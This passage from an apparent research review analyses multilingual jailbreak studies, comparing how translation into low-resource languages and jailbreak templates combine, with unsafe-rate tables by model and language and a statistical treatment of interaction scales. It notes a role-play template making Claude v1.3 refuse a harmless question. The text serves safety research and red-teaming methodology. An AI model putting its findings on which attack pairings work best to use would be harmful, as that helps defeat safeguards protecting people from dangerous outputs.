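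Translation showed the opposite pattern. Importance was concentrated on a few words in languages where the attack worked and spread over many words in languages where it failed. So a wide spread can't explain why jailbreaks work in general. Templates and translation may affect the model in different ways, but the evidence for this contrast is a few chosen examples.

In a second analysis, Li and colleagues took 28 questions in all nine languages, computed gradients from the model's last layer for each one, and reduced the results to points on a two-dimensional plot. The points formed a compact cluster and a looser region. English, Chinese and French questions were more often in the cluster, while Swahili, Russian and Arabic ones were more often in the looser region, which the researchers linked to higher success rates. Russian doesn't fit this very well, because its unsafe rate on this model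 was 54.0%, almost the same as the 54.5% for Chinese.

The plot suggests that the model handles languages differently, which is not in dispute. It would support the view that templates override language only if the two regions merged once the questions were inside a template, and the researchers did not make that comparison.

### Chinese dialects and a search over framings

The result that most strongly favours the template comes from Xu (2026), *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*. Earlier researchers had jailbroken models with prompts in classical Chinese, an old written form of the language, using an automated search over ways to frame the request. Xu separated the effect of the language from that of the framing, and added two living varieties of Chinese, Shanghainese and Cantonese. Xu tested 50 harmful requests on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner in May 2026.

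When Xu sent the requests without the search, the unsafe rate was between 0% and 8% in English, Mandarin and the three varieties. With the search, it was between 98% and 100% in every case, including standard Mandarin. In a further test, Xu replaced the culturally specific framings with neutral ones, and the rate reached 100% in English too. Xu concludes that dialect is neither necessary nor sufficient for the attack to succeed.

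This is good evidence that the framing explained the earlier success, but weaker evidence about low-resource languages in general. These varieties share much of their writing with Mandarin, which both models handle well, so the models may interpret a request in Shanghainese much more easily than one in Yoruba. Xu also notes that the design does not fully separate the effect of the search from that of the framings it draws on. A fixed template, used once, might not have reduced the differences between varieties in the same way.

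Another problem, which Xu acknowledges, is that at least 49 of the 50 requests succeeded in every condition, leaving almost no room for a difference to appear. The unsafe rate also counts a request as a success if any attempt in the search worked, which pushes all the rates towards 100%. The number of attempts leaves more room for differences. On GPT-4o, the search needed an average of 2.6 attempts in classical Chinese, 3.5 in Shanghainese and 5.1 in Cantonese. The framings also differed between these varieties, so language may not be the only reason.

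The 100% rate with the search depends partly on the judge. It fell to 88.8% when Xu had a second model score a sample of the responses. The rate without the search stayed close to zero under both judges, so the large difference between the two remains.

### What a ceiling can and cannot hide

If a template works on 95% of English requests, translation can add at most 5 percentage points. Equal success rates near 100% for English and translated requests therefore can't show that language has no effect.

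The same problem can instead make language look more important than the template, because a template can add little when plain requests in that language already succeed often. *IndicSafeEval* measured how much persuasive framing added to plain harmful requests in Indian languages. The framing added 31.6 points on Gemma 3 4B and 39.1 on Qwen3 8B, but only 11.0 on Llama 3.1 8B, which already answered many of the plain requests. Someone who looked only at Llama might conclude that language matters more than framing.

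When a template's unsafe rate in English is already close to 100%, there is little room to detect whether translation makes it more effective, but a loss of effectiveness would still be visible. Such a loss occurred on Qwen2.5 14B, where the unsafe rate for the rule-based template that Atil and colleagues used fell from 99.5% in English to 71.0% in Telugu.

A ceiling also doesn't fully explain why the rates on ChatGPT were level across language groups. Without the template, the low-resource average in MultiJail was 10.6 points above the high-resource one. If that gap had remained with the template, the low-resource rate would have been about 92%, still below the 100% ceiling. The actual rate was 79%. So the extra vulnerability of low-resource languages disappeared on ChatGPT, at least in percentage points. The template may have overridden it, as Deng and colleagues suggest. Or the low-resource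 languages may have both weakened refusals and made the requests harder to understand, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

### Rates below the ceiling

A better test uses a template that works often enough to matter, but not so often that language can't change the result. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides such a test in English and Chinese. Both are high-resource languages, so the comparison shows the effect of changing the language without switching to one with little training text.

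The researchers used 32 harmful questions, 12 of their own and 20 adapted from two existing benchmarks. (The abstract describes them as 32 types of attack.) They put each question to four models 25 times in each language and in each of six versions: plain, inside a full template, and inside four reduced templates that each lacked one component. Human reviewers counted a response as unsafe only if it contained concrete harmful content. These are the unsafe rates for the plain questions and the full template:

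| Model | Plain English | Plain Chinese | Template in English | Template in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 6.6% | 32.2% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% | 15.3% | 69.1% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.7% | 15.3% | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.0% | 1.3% | 79.7% | 89.3% |

The modest version of the view clearly holds here. In English, the template raised unsafe rates by 32 to 80 points. Changing both the question and the template to Chinese raised them by at most another 16 points. Huang and colleagues say that Chinese prompts consistently had higher success rates, but this was not true of Gemini with the full template.

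Their reduced templates also give some support to the stronger version. With the template that left out only the role-play setting, the unsafe rate was higher in Chinese than in English by 20.5 points on GPT-4o, 19.1 on DeepSeek-R1, 38.0 on Gemini and 11.1 on Qwen-Max. With the role-play setting included, the gap was smaller on all four models, at 6.3 points on GPT-4o. GPT-4o's rates were below 40% with both templates, so a ceiling effect cannot explain its smaller gap. Role play seems to have reduced the effect of language on GPT-4o, though the size of the reduction is uncertain with only 32 questions.

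The logical formulas that Atil and colleagues tried on GPT-4o also produced similar average unsafe rates at every language resource level, between 56% and 60%, well below the maximum. However, the researchers translated only some of the terms in each formula and kept its logical form, so less of the prompt changed between languages than in an ordinary translation.

Their rule-based template had the opposite effect on the same model. Unsafe rates for plain requests were between 3% and 8% in all ten languages, but with the template they ranged from 5.0% in Turkish to 82.0% in Bengali. The formulas had worked far more often in English than this template did, so the view that the template accounts for most of an attack's success may hold mainly for attacks that already work well in English.

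Switching from English to another language can also make attacks much less effective. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compared attacks in English and Spanish on models that accept both text and images. The unsafe rate fell from 18.1% in English to 11.2% in Spanish on GPT-5, and from 50.5% to 32.0% on Pixtral Large. Attacks that relied on wording were less effective in Spanish, while visually explicit ones were more effective. Different groups of people judged the responses in each language, but if one group had been more lenient, the results for both kinds of attack would probably have shifted in the same direction.

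*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, a study of conversations in African languages, found nearly the reverse of the pattern in MultiJail. Language had no statistically significant effect on the unsafe rate for single requests, perhaps because so few succeeded, but it had a clear effect in conversations. If a strong attack always made language irrelevant, the conversations should have had similar unsafe rates in all five languages.

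More recent support for the view comes from tests of AI agents, models that can use tools to carry out tasks. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) used persona-based conversations to ask GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Next for help with illicit tasks. The seven languages included Urdu and Telugu, which are low-resource by the CommonCrawl measure. In English, Qwen3-Next's average score for carrying out the tasks was 35.1 with single requests and 72.7 with these conversations. Neither the success rate nor the score was consistently higher in lower-resource languages.

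One would expect this result if the persona and the conversation accounted for most of the attack's success. But an agent that agrees to an illicit task must still follow the instructions and use its tools correctly, and it may do this less well in Telugu than in English. If it also refuses less often in Telugu, the two effects could offset each other and leave the success rate about the same.

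## The case that the two get in each other's way

A change of language may distort the request, lower the quality of the answer or give the model another reason to refuse, besides making the template harder to follow. On this view, adding translation to a template that already works in English will often weaken the attack.

In some of the results above, combining translation with a template produced a lower unsafe rate than the template alone. On Qwen2.5 14B, the rule-based template that Atil and colleagues used succeeded more than a quarter less often when the requests were in Telugu. The scripted conversations in isiZulu and isiXhosa also worked less often than the same conversations in English. Two studies from 2026 looked directly for interactions between translation and templates.

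### Twelve transformations in 132 pairs

In Bugnot and colleagues' study of paired transformations, a language model rewrote the request to apply each of the twelve transformations. Translation used a randomly chosen language, and role play gave the model a brief role, such as an expert in some field. The other ten included fictional framing, paraphrasing, encryption, stray characters and false claims of special privileges.

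The researchers combined two transformations by passing the output of the first to the second, so the order could matter. They applied all 132 ordered pairs to 520 harmful requests and sent the results to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and an older DeepSeek chat model. They call this "naive" chaining because they did not adjust the prompts based on the models' responses.

A pair of transformations passed only if traces of both survived in the final prompt and the pair succeeded more often than the better one did alone. A pair would fail the first condition if, for example, the second transformation turned a translated request back into English.

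Language-model classifiers checked whether both transformations were still present, with about 92% accuracy on a sample that the researchers labelled by hand. A response counted as a success only if one classifier labelled it unsafe and another judged that it fulfilled the original request, so a harmful answer to a different question counted as a failure.

Only 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs passed both tests, depending on the model. No pair outperformed both of its parts on all three models.

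Some of the failures happened before the target model saw the prompt. For instance, when stray characters were added first, the final prompt rarely showed clear traces of both transformations. Bugnot and colleagues set aside about half of the pairs for each model because both transformations survived in too few prompts, but their formula gives the 5% to 14% as a share of all 132 pairs. Among the pairs they could compare properly, roughly twice that share passed, which is still a minority. The 5% to 14% figure therefore partly reflects the limits of automatic rewriting, which are unrelated to a model's safety training.

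These are the success rates for the transformations that matter most here, each used alone:

| Transformation | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Role play | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Fictional framing | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 11.9% | 14.8% | 7.0% |

Translation followed by fictional framing worked more often than translation alone, but less often than fictional framing alone with the request left in English. Fictional framing alone left at least 30% of the requests unanswered on every model, so the combination had room to improve on it. Reversing the order did not help either, since pairs that began with fictional framing generally did worse than fictional framing alone. Bugnot and colleagues conclude that fictional framing makes weaker transformations succeed more often but does not benefit from them.

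Translation and role play were both weak on their own, so their combination had much more room to improve. But no pair beat its better part on all three models, so this one must have failed to do so on at least one. This is weak evidence about more elaborate persona prompts, because the role play in this study succeeded on at most 8.3% of requests, far less often than the role-play template that Deng and colleagues used on ChatGPT.

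Two design choices make the comparison less exact. The researchers calculated each pair's rate only over the prompts in which both transformations survived, but the single rates over all 520 requests. If those prompts were harder or easier than the rest, the comparison is biased. The researchers also chose the target languages at random and did not report results by language, so readers cannot tell whether a low-resource language interacts with fictional framing differently from French or Spanish.

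### One template with answers in four languages

Addagada (2026), in *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, tested whether a strong template becomes stronger in another language. The template presents the harmful request as a data-completion task. The targets were two Google models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

There were 60 requests, half of them about general harms and half about financial crime, such as money laundering and evading sanctions. Addagada first sent each request plainly in English, then placed it inside the template and required the answer to be in English, Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. The request and the rest of the template stayed in English throughout. These are the unsafe rates:

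| Model and requests | Plain English | Template, English answer | Template, Spanish answer | Template, Hindi answer | Template, Arabic answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, general | 3.4% | 80.0% | 72.4% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| Flash, general | 0.0% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Flash-Lite, financial | 6.7% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 69.0% | 100.0% |
| Flash, financial | 0.0% | 100.0% | 62.1% | 60.0% | 33.3% |

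Eleven of the twelve non-English rates were below the English rate in the same row. The exception was Flash-Lite on the financial requests, where the template worked on all 30 requests in Arabic and on 29 in English. The largest drop was on Flash, from 100% in English to 33.3% in Arabic.

Addagada calculates that a result this lopsided would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. That overstates the evidence, because the twelve comparisons share four English rates. If one English rate were unusually high by chance, all three non-English rates in that row would look low by comparison. If each row counts as one comparison, the average non-English rate is lower than the English rate in all four, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen.

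The size of the drops is better evidence than their number. On the financial requests, Flash's rates fell by 38 points in Spanish, 40 in Hindi and 67 in Arabic, and each drop is too large to attribute to chance, even with only 30 requests. On the general requests, only Flash-Lite's drop in Hindi was large enough to be convincing by itself.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the main judge and one of the targets. To check for bias, Addagada repeated the experiment with 20 requests per condition and had a DeepSeek model label the responses as well. The two judges agreed on 93.1% of the labels, and the drop in Arabic appeared again. No human checked these labels, but a bias specific to Google's models probably doesn't explain the result.

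A more serious problem is that the experiment changed only the language of the answer. The main reason to expect the two methods to reinforce each other is that models react more weakly to harm when they read a request in a low-resource language. The models in this experiment read every request in English, so they should have detected the harm as well as usual. The experiment kept the difficulty of writing in another language but removed much of what might have made the attack stronger.

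The template also worked so well in English that using another language could raise its success rate only slightly. Addagada notes that in the study that introduced the template, it succeeded at most 24% of the time on GPT-5.4 and never on six of the ten OpenAI models tested. A model that mostly resists the template in English would be a fairer test of whether the template and translation reinforce each other.

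None of the languages is low-resource by the CommonCrawl measure, as Addagada acknowledges. The study also never requires a non-English answer to a plain request, so it has no equivalent of L, the rate for translation alone, which is needed to calculate the interaction. Its comparison of the template with and without the language requirement does show that the requirement usually weakened this attack on these two models. But it is the work of one independent researcher, who calls it a pilot, and the main results come from a single run.

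### Poorer answers and extra refusals

Addagada suggests two reasons for the drops. One is that the models wrote poorer answers in other languages. If the template already keeps the model from refusing, switching to a language with weaker safeguards adds little, and success depends on whether the model can produce a useful answer. The judge required answers to be specific and usable, so a vague answer in Hindi counted as a failure even if the model hadn't refused.

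Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for this in *The Jailbreak Tax*. The quality of harmful answers is hard to measure, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. In one experiment, they instructed Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, to refuse mathematics questions. They then used jailbreaks to get answers and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy before the instruction.

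Translating the questions into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili reduced accuracy on the hardest problems by more than 40%. The original model solved 44.5% of these problems, so it would have solved fewer than 27% after translation. Refusals do not explain the drop, because the researchers measured accuracy only over the questions the model answered.

When Nikolić and colleagues jailbroke a model by only adding a system instruction to answer the forbidden questions, the model lost no accuracy. This suggests that the losses under other jailbreaks came from changing the question, which is consistent with translation lowering the quality of answers that a template could have obtained in English. But the researchers did not combine translation with a template, and small translation errors may affect a maths problem more than a request for an insulting message.

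It is unclear how long this cause will matter. Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. However, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that jailbroken Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. If the same is true of translation, interference from poor answers should shrink as models improve.

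The other reason Addagada gives is extra refusals. On the financial requests, Flash often ignored the language instruction, and 78% to 89% of its responses in the Spanish and Arabic conditions were in English. Poor Arabic therefore can't explain most of the drop to 33.3%. Addagada's explanation is that the unusual demand for another language acted as a further warning sign, so the model declined or deflected in English.

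That is plausible, but the study reports only how often the attack succeeded, not how many of the failures were refusals. A simpler explanation may be that the template relies on the model continuing a pattern set by harmless English examples, and a demand for Arabic breaks that pattern. Testing an equally odd demand that kept the answer in English, such as a strict length limit, would have helped to separate these explanations.

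The Hindi results are better evidence for the poorer-answers explanation. About 90% of the responses that should have been in Hindi were in Hindi, yet the unsafe rate fell for both models and both sets of requests. The Spanish and Arabic results are harder to interpret because responses in the wrong language were more common.

The best evidence for languages that really are low-resource comes from the conversations in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*. When native speakers ran them, success rates for individual speakers ranged from 29% to 79% in isiZulu and from 87% to 91% in Afrikaans. If isiZulu weakened every attack by a fixed amount, its speakers should have had more similar results. Some of the interference seems to come from how a person words the messages and reacts to the replies, so a skilled attacker may be able to avoid it.

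### Templates that prompt refusal

Adding a template can also make a translation attack less effective. Popular templates circulate publicly, so developers can train models to refuse them. A model trained this way might refuse a translated request because of the template around it, even if it would have answered the translated request alone. The combination would then succeed less often than translation alone.

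A role-play template alone can make a model refuse a harmless question, as it did with Claude v1.3. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tried four popular role-play templates on the model, and three of them failed on all 32 harmful requests. (They write that every role-play attack failed, but their full results show an unsafe rate of 9% for the fourth.) Claude answered the harmless question without a template but failed to answer it inside two of the four.

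GPT-4, by contrast, refused every harmful request inside one of the same persona prompts but answered the harmless question, so it could apparently tell the two apart. A model like that would be less likely to refuse a translated request just because of the template, and the outcome would depend more on whether it detected the harm in the other language.

Some current models may also respond more safely when a request has the form of a jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then with eleven attacks. The average unsafe rate rose from 11.1% to 18.7% with the attacks, but the rate fell for three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6.

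These three models may have recognized the attacks and refused them, or they may have misunderstood the altered requests. The judge may also have misread unusual responses, and Maple and colleagues say that they can't distinguish these explanations from their results. The judge labelled as unsafe 37.9% of the responses that humans had labelled safe. Across all eight models, role play and other templates had the highest average unsafe rate of any kind of attack, at 35.7%, while encodings and small changes to the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. So templates still worked fairly often on these models, and other attacks may account for much of the drop on the three larger ones.

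A template that triggers refusals in English may not do so in another language, as Atil and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 4.

### Why particular pairs may still reinforce each other

Some pairs can be strong even when the success rate across many pairs is low. Bugnot and colleagues tested 132 ordered pairs, and on each of the three models, several pairs beat both of their parts. An attacker can choose the best pair for a given model. Only four of the 132 pairs combine translation with role play or fictional framing, so the share of 5% to 14% mostly describes other combinations.

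One of these successful pairs translated the request and then added examples of a model complying with harmful requests. On DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the pair worked more often than either step alone, but on GPT-4 Turbo it did not. So translation can reinforce another technique even when nobody adapts the prompt to the model, but results on one model don't reliably predict results on another.

Bugnot and colleagues chose naive chaining to isolate the interactions, and they regard their results as a lower bound on the threat. A real attacker could revise a translation that the model misunderstood, try another language or add a third technique. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the most successful attacks combined more than two techniques, which a study of pairs would miss. More attempts raise the chance of finding a combination that works, but they do not make the typical combination stronger.

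Interference and reinforcement could both be real, with the outcome depending partly on how well the model resists the template in English. Translating the prompt, or asking for an answer in another language, weakened attacks that already worked well in English, such as fictional framing and Addagada's template. The strongest signs of reinforcement came from Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which mostly resisted the rule-based template in English.

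Some of this contrast is unavoidable, since a success rate that starts at 100% or zero can move in only one direction. A low starting rate also doesn't guarantee that translation will raise it, since the rule-based template worked even less often on GPT-4o in Turkish than in English.

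## Whether the gains add up depends on the scale

A rise in the unsafe rate from 1% to 10% and a rise from 72% to 81% are both gains of 9 percentage points. But the first makes unsafe answers ten times as common, while the second makes them only about an eighth more common. Whether translation helps a jailbreak template as much as it helps a plain request therefore depends on whether one compares percentage points or ratios.

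Medical researchers face the same problem when they study two causes of a disease or two drugs together. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses a study of smoking and asbestos. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The two causes seem to reinforce each other if one adds their effects, because the combined risk is about 3 percentage points higher than the separate increases predict. If one multiplies the effects instead, the combined risk is lower than predicted. Asbestos alone multiplied the risk by about 6 and smoking alone by nearly 9, which predicts a risk about 53 times that of people with neither exposure, but the actual risk was only 41 times as high.

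VanderWeele and Knol explain that if both causes have an effect, the combined risk must differ from the sum, from the product, or from both. Finding an interaction on some scale therefore shows little more than that both causes have an effect.

### Four predictions for the combined rate

Four rules are useful for predicting the unsafe rate when jailbreaks are combined. As before, P, L, T and B are the unsafe rates for plain English, translation alone, the template alone and both together.

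The simplest rule predicts that the combination will do as well as the better single attack, so the prediction is the higher of L and T. Pharmacologists call this the highest single agent, and Bugnot and colleagues used it as their test of synergy. A combination that beats it is more dangerous than either part, but Foucquier and Guedj (2015), in *Analysis of drug combinations*, warn that this is very limited evidence of synergy, because even two effects that only add up would pass this test.

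Another rule adds the two separate gains to the baseline P, which gives L + T − P. It subtracts P once because L and T both include the requests that the model would have answered without any attack.

The third rule treats translation and the template as two independent chances to break a refusal. If each attack breaks half of all refusals, a quarter survive both, so the rule predicts an unsafe rate of 75%. Pharmacologists call this Bliss independence. The usual formula, 1 − (1 − L)(1 − T), assumes that models refuse every plain request. Since they answer a few, the product should be divided by 1 − P to avoid counting those answers twice.

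The last rule uses odds, the number of unsafe answers for each answer that is not unsafe. A rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The rule assumes that translation multiplies the odds by the same factor, called the odds ratio, with or without the template. The predicted odds are the odds for L times the odds for T, divided by the odds for P. Odds can rise without limit, so the prediction always converts back to a rate below 100%.

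Multiplying the rates themselves, as in the lung cancer example, can produce predictions above 100%. For the MultiJail averages, it gives an unsafe rate of about 1,166% on ChatGPT and 177% on GPT-4. Rate ratios work well for rare outcomes, but unsafe answers to a strong template are not rare.

### MultiJail under each rule

Deng and colleagues did not calculate these predictions, but their four rates are enough to do so. These are the results for the average of their nine languages:

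| Rule | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Better single attack | 72.1% | 28.3% |
| Independent chances | 74.7% | 31.9% |
| Sum of the gains | 81.6% | 33.3% |
| Constant odds ratio | 97.9% | 72.2% |
| **Actual combined rate** | **80.9%** | **40.7%** |

On ChatGPT, the combined rate is 6 points higher than independence predicts, almost equal to the sum, and 17 points lower than a constant odds ratio predicts. The same result could therefore be correctly described as reinforcement, simple addition or diminishing returns, depending on which prediction it is compared with. On GPT-4, the combined rate exceeds the first three predictions but is more than 30 points below the last.

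The diminishing returns are clearer in the odds ratios. Translation multiplied ChatGPT's odds of an unsafe answer by 17.9 for plain requests, but only by 1.6 for requests inside the template. For GPT-4, the factors were 6.6 and 1.7.

ChatGPT's average combined rate is close to the sum partly because differences between the language groups cancel out. The combined rate was 6 points above the sum in the high-resource languages, 1 point below it in the medium-resource ones and 7 points below it in the low-resource ones. Translation therefore added least to the template in the languages where it worked best alone. On GPT-4, the combined rate in the low-resource languages averaged 7 points above the sum, about the same gap as across all nine languages.

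Individual languages vary even more. For Bengali on ChatGPT, the sum predicts an unsafe rate of 99.7%. The actual rate was 83.2%, well below that but 3 points above the prediction from independent chances. On GPT-4, the rate for Bengali was close to the sum, while the rate for Javanese exceeded it by nearly 14 points.

### Requests that only the combination unlocks

The sum has a more concrete meaning than the other predictions, because it is the highest value B can reach if the combination works on exactly the requests that translation or the template would work on alone. B equals the sum when the only requests both methods work on are those that need no attack at all. If the overlap is due to chance, B matches the prediction from independence. If translation works only on requests that the template also works on, it adds nothing, and B equals T.

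If the combined attack's success rate exceeds the sum of the two attacks' separate rates, some requests must succeed only when the attacks are combined. VanderWeele and Knol give this as one reason to measure interactions on an additive scale, which can sometimes show that some people would become ill only if exposed to both causes.

GPT-4's unsafe rate was 5.96% with translation alone and 28.25% with the template alone. Even if the two never worked on the same request, they could account for only 34.2% together. The combination reached 40.7%, so in at least 6.5% of cases, counting each request in each language as a case, GPT-4 must have given an unsafe answer to the combination after resisting both parts. In Javanese the minimum is 12.7%, or 40 of the 315 requests. The true numbers are probably higher, because the two attacks must overlap to some extent.

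This reasoning depends on the judge's labels being right and on GPT-4 giving much the same answers if asked again, which its low-variation setting makes likely. ChatGPT's average over the nine languages doesn't support the same conclusion, because its two separate rates add up to more than its combined rate. In the high-resource languages, though, ChatGPT's separate rates add up to 76.4% and its combined rate was 81.9%, so at least 5.5% of the cases there must have succeeded only with the combination.

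### Equal pushes and unequal gains

The refusal threshold described earlier helps to explain why the rules disagree. That example treated all requests alike, but a model refuses some requests much more firmly than others. Suppose each request has a hidden refusal score, and the model answers only when the score is below zero. Plain English requests have an average score of 25, and their scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Translation lowers every score by 10, and templates of different strengths lower every score by different amounts:

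| Template | Unsafe rate in English | Unsafe rate with translation | Gain from translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 6.7% | 6 points |
| Weak (lowers scores by 10) | 6.7% | 30.9% | 24 points |
| Medium (lowers scores by 25) | 50.0% | 84.1% | 34 points |
| Strong (lowers scores by 45) | 97.7% | 99.9% | 2 points |

Translation lowers the score by 10 in every row. With no template, most requests are so far above the threshold that they are still refused. The weak and medium templates bring many more requests close enough to the threshold for translation to get them answered. The strong template alone brings nearly all requests below the threshold, so translation can add little.

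Translation and the weak template don't change each other's effect on the score. Each has an unsafe rate of 6.7%, which would add up to about 13%, but the combination reaches 31%, which looks like strong reinforcement. With the strong template, the gain from translation nearly disappears, which could look like evidence that the template overrides language.

Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, call such interactions "removable" because they can appear or disappear with the choice of scale. Rohrer and Arslan give floors and ceilings as examples. *Non-significant p-values?* (2018) makes a similar point about logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. Even if the model contains no interaction, one appears when researchers convert its results into probabilities.

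If translation and the template each lowered the score by as much together as they do alone, though, MultiJail's combined unsafe rates would be higher than they are. Assuming normally distributed scores, ChatGPT's separate rates correspond to a drop of 1.2 standard deviations from translation and 3.1 from the template. Adding these drops gives an expected unsafe rate of about 96%, compared with the actual 81%. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 58%, compared with the actual 41%.

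So ChatGPT's ceiling only partly explains why translation added so little to the template. Judging by the combined rates, translation lowered the score by only 0.3 standard deviations on both models once the template was present. The two attacks may have overlapped inside the model, or some translated requests may have been harder to follow. The template may also have worked very well on some requests and hardly at all on others, leaving few near the threshold. The four rates are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

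### Why synergy does not reveal a mechanism

A combined rate above the prediction does not prove that translation and templates exploit different weaknesses. Foucquier and Guedj describe a paradox that shows why. Suppose someone divides a drug between two tubes and a researcher tests them as if they were different drugs. A dose of 4 from either tube has an effect of 25%. The researcher would expect the two doses together to have an effect of 50% if the effects add, or about 44% if they are independent. But a double dose of this drug has an effect of 91%, so the researcher would report strong synergy between two tubes of the same drug.

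The drug has a steep S-shaped response curve, much like the one a refusal threshold creates. *A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations* (2020) found in simulations that when two drugs acted like different strengths of the same drug, Bliss independence made them look synergistic if their curves were steep and antagonistic if their curves were shallow.

Pharmacologists can avoid this by testing several doses of each drug and checking whether the combination needs less of the drugs to reach a given effect than their separate dose-response curves predict. This approach, called Loewe additivity, is hard to apply to jailbreaks because a template or a language has no obvious dose. A researcher could rank templates by strength, but cutting a template in half does not produce a weaker version of the same attack.

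Two attacks on the same weak refusal mechanism could therefore produce the same four rates as attacks on separate mechanisms. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of reporting guidelines for medical research, likewise warns that researchers cannot infer a particular biological mechanism from whether risks add or multiply. Supporting the theory that templates exploit competing objectives and translation exploits mismatched generalization requires evidence from inside the models, or from defences that stop only one kind of attack.

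### How precise the predictions are

Even a prediction on the right scale can be wrong by several percentage points, because the separate rates are uncertain. MultiJail has only one set of English results for the template, from 315 requests. If those requests are a sample of the harmful requests people might make, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points for both models.

The rates for the other languages come from 2,835 answers per model and condition, but these answers are not independent, because the same 315 requests recur in all nine languages. If GPT-4 readily answers a request in Thai, it may also readily answer it in Italian. GPT-4's combined rate exceeded the sum by 7.5 points. If the results for the four conditions were unrelated, the margin of error on this figure would be roughly 5.5 to 8 points, depending on how closely the languages agree.

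The results are probably related, however, because every condition uses the same requests. A set of requests that happens to be easy will raise both T and B, and some of that error cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, so the margin of error could be smaller. Calculating it properly would require the result for each request, because the published averages do not show which requests succeeded in more than one condition.

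The odds ratios are less certain because they depend heavily on the unsafe rate for plain English requests. ChatGPT gave an unsafe answer to two of those 315 requests. With one unsafe answer, translation's odds ratio would have been about 36 instead of 18, and with three it would have been about 12. Deng and colleagues also ran the plain requests three more times with a setting that let ChatGPT's answers vary. The average unsafe rates were 0.42% in English and 11.44% in the other languages, which give an odds ratio of about 31. The difference in percentage points changed much less, from 9.6 to 11.0.

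Even so, ChatGPT's shortfall on the odds scale is hard to explain by chance variation in the plain English rate. Two unsafe answers in 315 are reasonably compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. At that rate, a constant odds ratio would predict a combined rate of 93%, still well above the actual 81%. For GPT-4, the same calculation lowers the prediction from 72% to 46%, which is close enough to the actual 41% to leave some doubt about the shortfall.

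The results for the three-part combination in *Jailbroken* are even less certain, because Wei and colleagues tested it on only 32 requests. If the three techniques worked independently, the expected unsafe rate would be 59% on GPT-4 (61% without the correction for plain requests) and 48% on Claude v1.3. The actual rates were 56% on GPT-4 and 66% on Claude v1.3.

The techniques appear to act independently on GPT-4 and reinforce each other on Claude. GPT-4 gave one fewer unsafe answer than predicted, and Claude gave about six more. The margin of error on each combined rate is about 17 points, even before allowing for errors in the prediction, so Claude's 18-point excess is suggestive at best. Assuming a constant odds ratio gives no usable prediction for Claude, because Claude answered none of the plain requests and an odds ratio is undefined when the starting odds are zero.

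### Results that hold on every scale

Some interactions do not depend on the choice of scale. VanderWeele and Knol describe "qualitative" interactions, in which a treatment helps one group and harms another. Stretching or compressing the scale can change the size of an effect but not its direction.

Claude Sonnet 4's results in the study by Atil and colleagues are of this kind. The rule-based template lowered the unsafe rate in English from 6.0% to zero, perhaps because the model recognized the template, but raised it in Swahili from 6.0% to 47.5%. It also raised the rates in Bengali and Telugu. No choice of scale can make these effects equal. If the judge's labels are right, at least 41.5% of the requests succeeded only when Swahili and the template were combined.

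GPT-4o's effects were all in the same direction, but its combined rate in Bengali was far higher than any of the four rules predicts. The better single attack predicts 15.0%, independence 18.5%, the sum 19.0% and a constant odds ratio 26.9%, while the actual rate was 82.0%. GPT-4o's combined rates in Swahili and Telugu also exceed all four predictions, by smaller but still large margins. These results are much better evidence of reinforcement than MultiJail's GPT-4 results, which exceed some predictions and fall short of others.

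An equally strict test for interference would be whether translation raises the unsafe rate for plain requests but lowers it for requests inside a template. ChatGPT's results in Javanese fit this pattern, but the drop with the template is only two requests. Gemini 1.5 Pro's results also fit it in the English and Chinese tests by Huang and colleagues, where Chinese raised the rate for plain questions by 10.6 points and lowered it with the full template by 2.5 points. A drop that small on only 32 questions could easily be chance. Addagada found much larger drops, but did not test the language requirement without the template.

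### A model for the four conditions

A sound study would put the same requests through all four conditions and analyse every answer, instead of comparing four averages. A suitable method is mixed-effects logistic regression. In its simplest form, the model is:

log odds of an unsafe answer = a + b × translated + c × template + d × (translated × template) + request

"Translated" and "template" are 1 when that attack is present and 0 otherwise. The number a is the starting level for plain English, and b and c are the separate effects of translation and the template. The product of the two variables is 1 only when both attacks are present, so d is the interaction. If d is zero, translation has the same odds ratio with and without the template. The last term gives each request its own difficulty, because the same requests recur in every condition.

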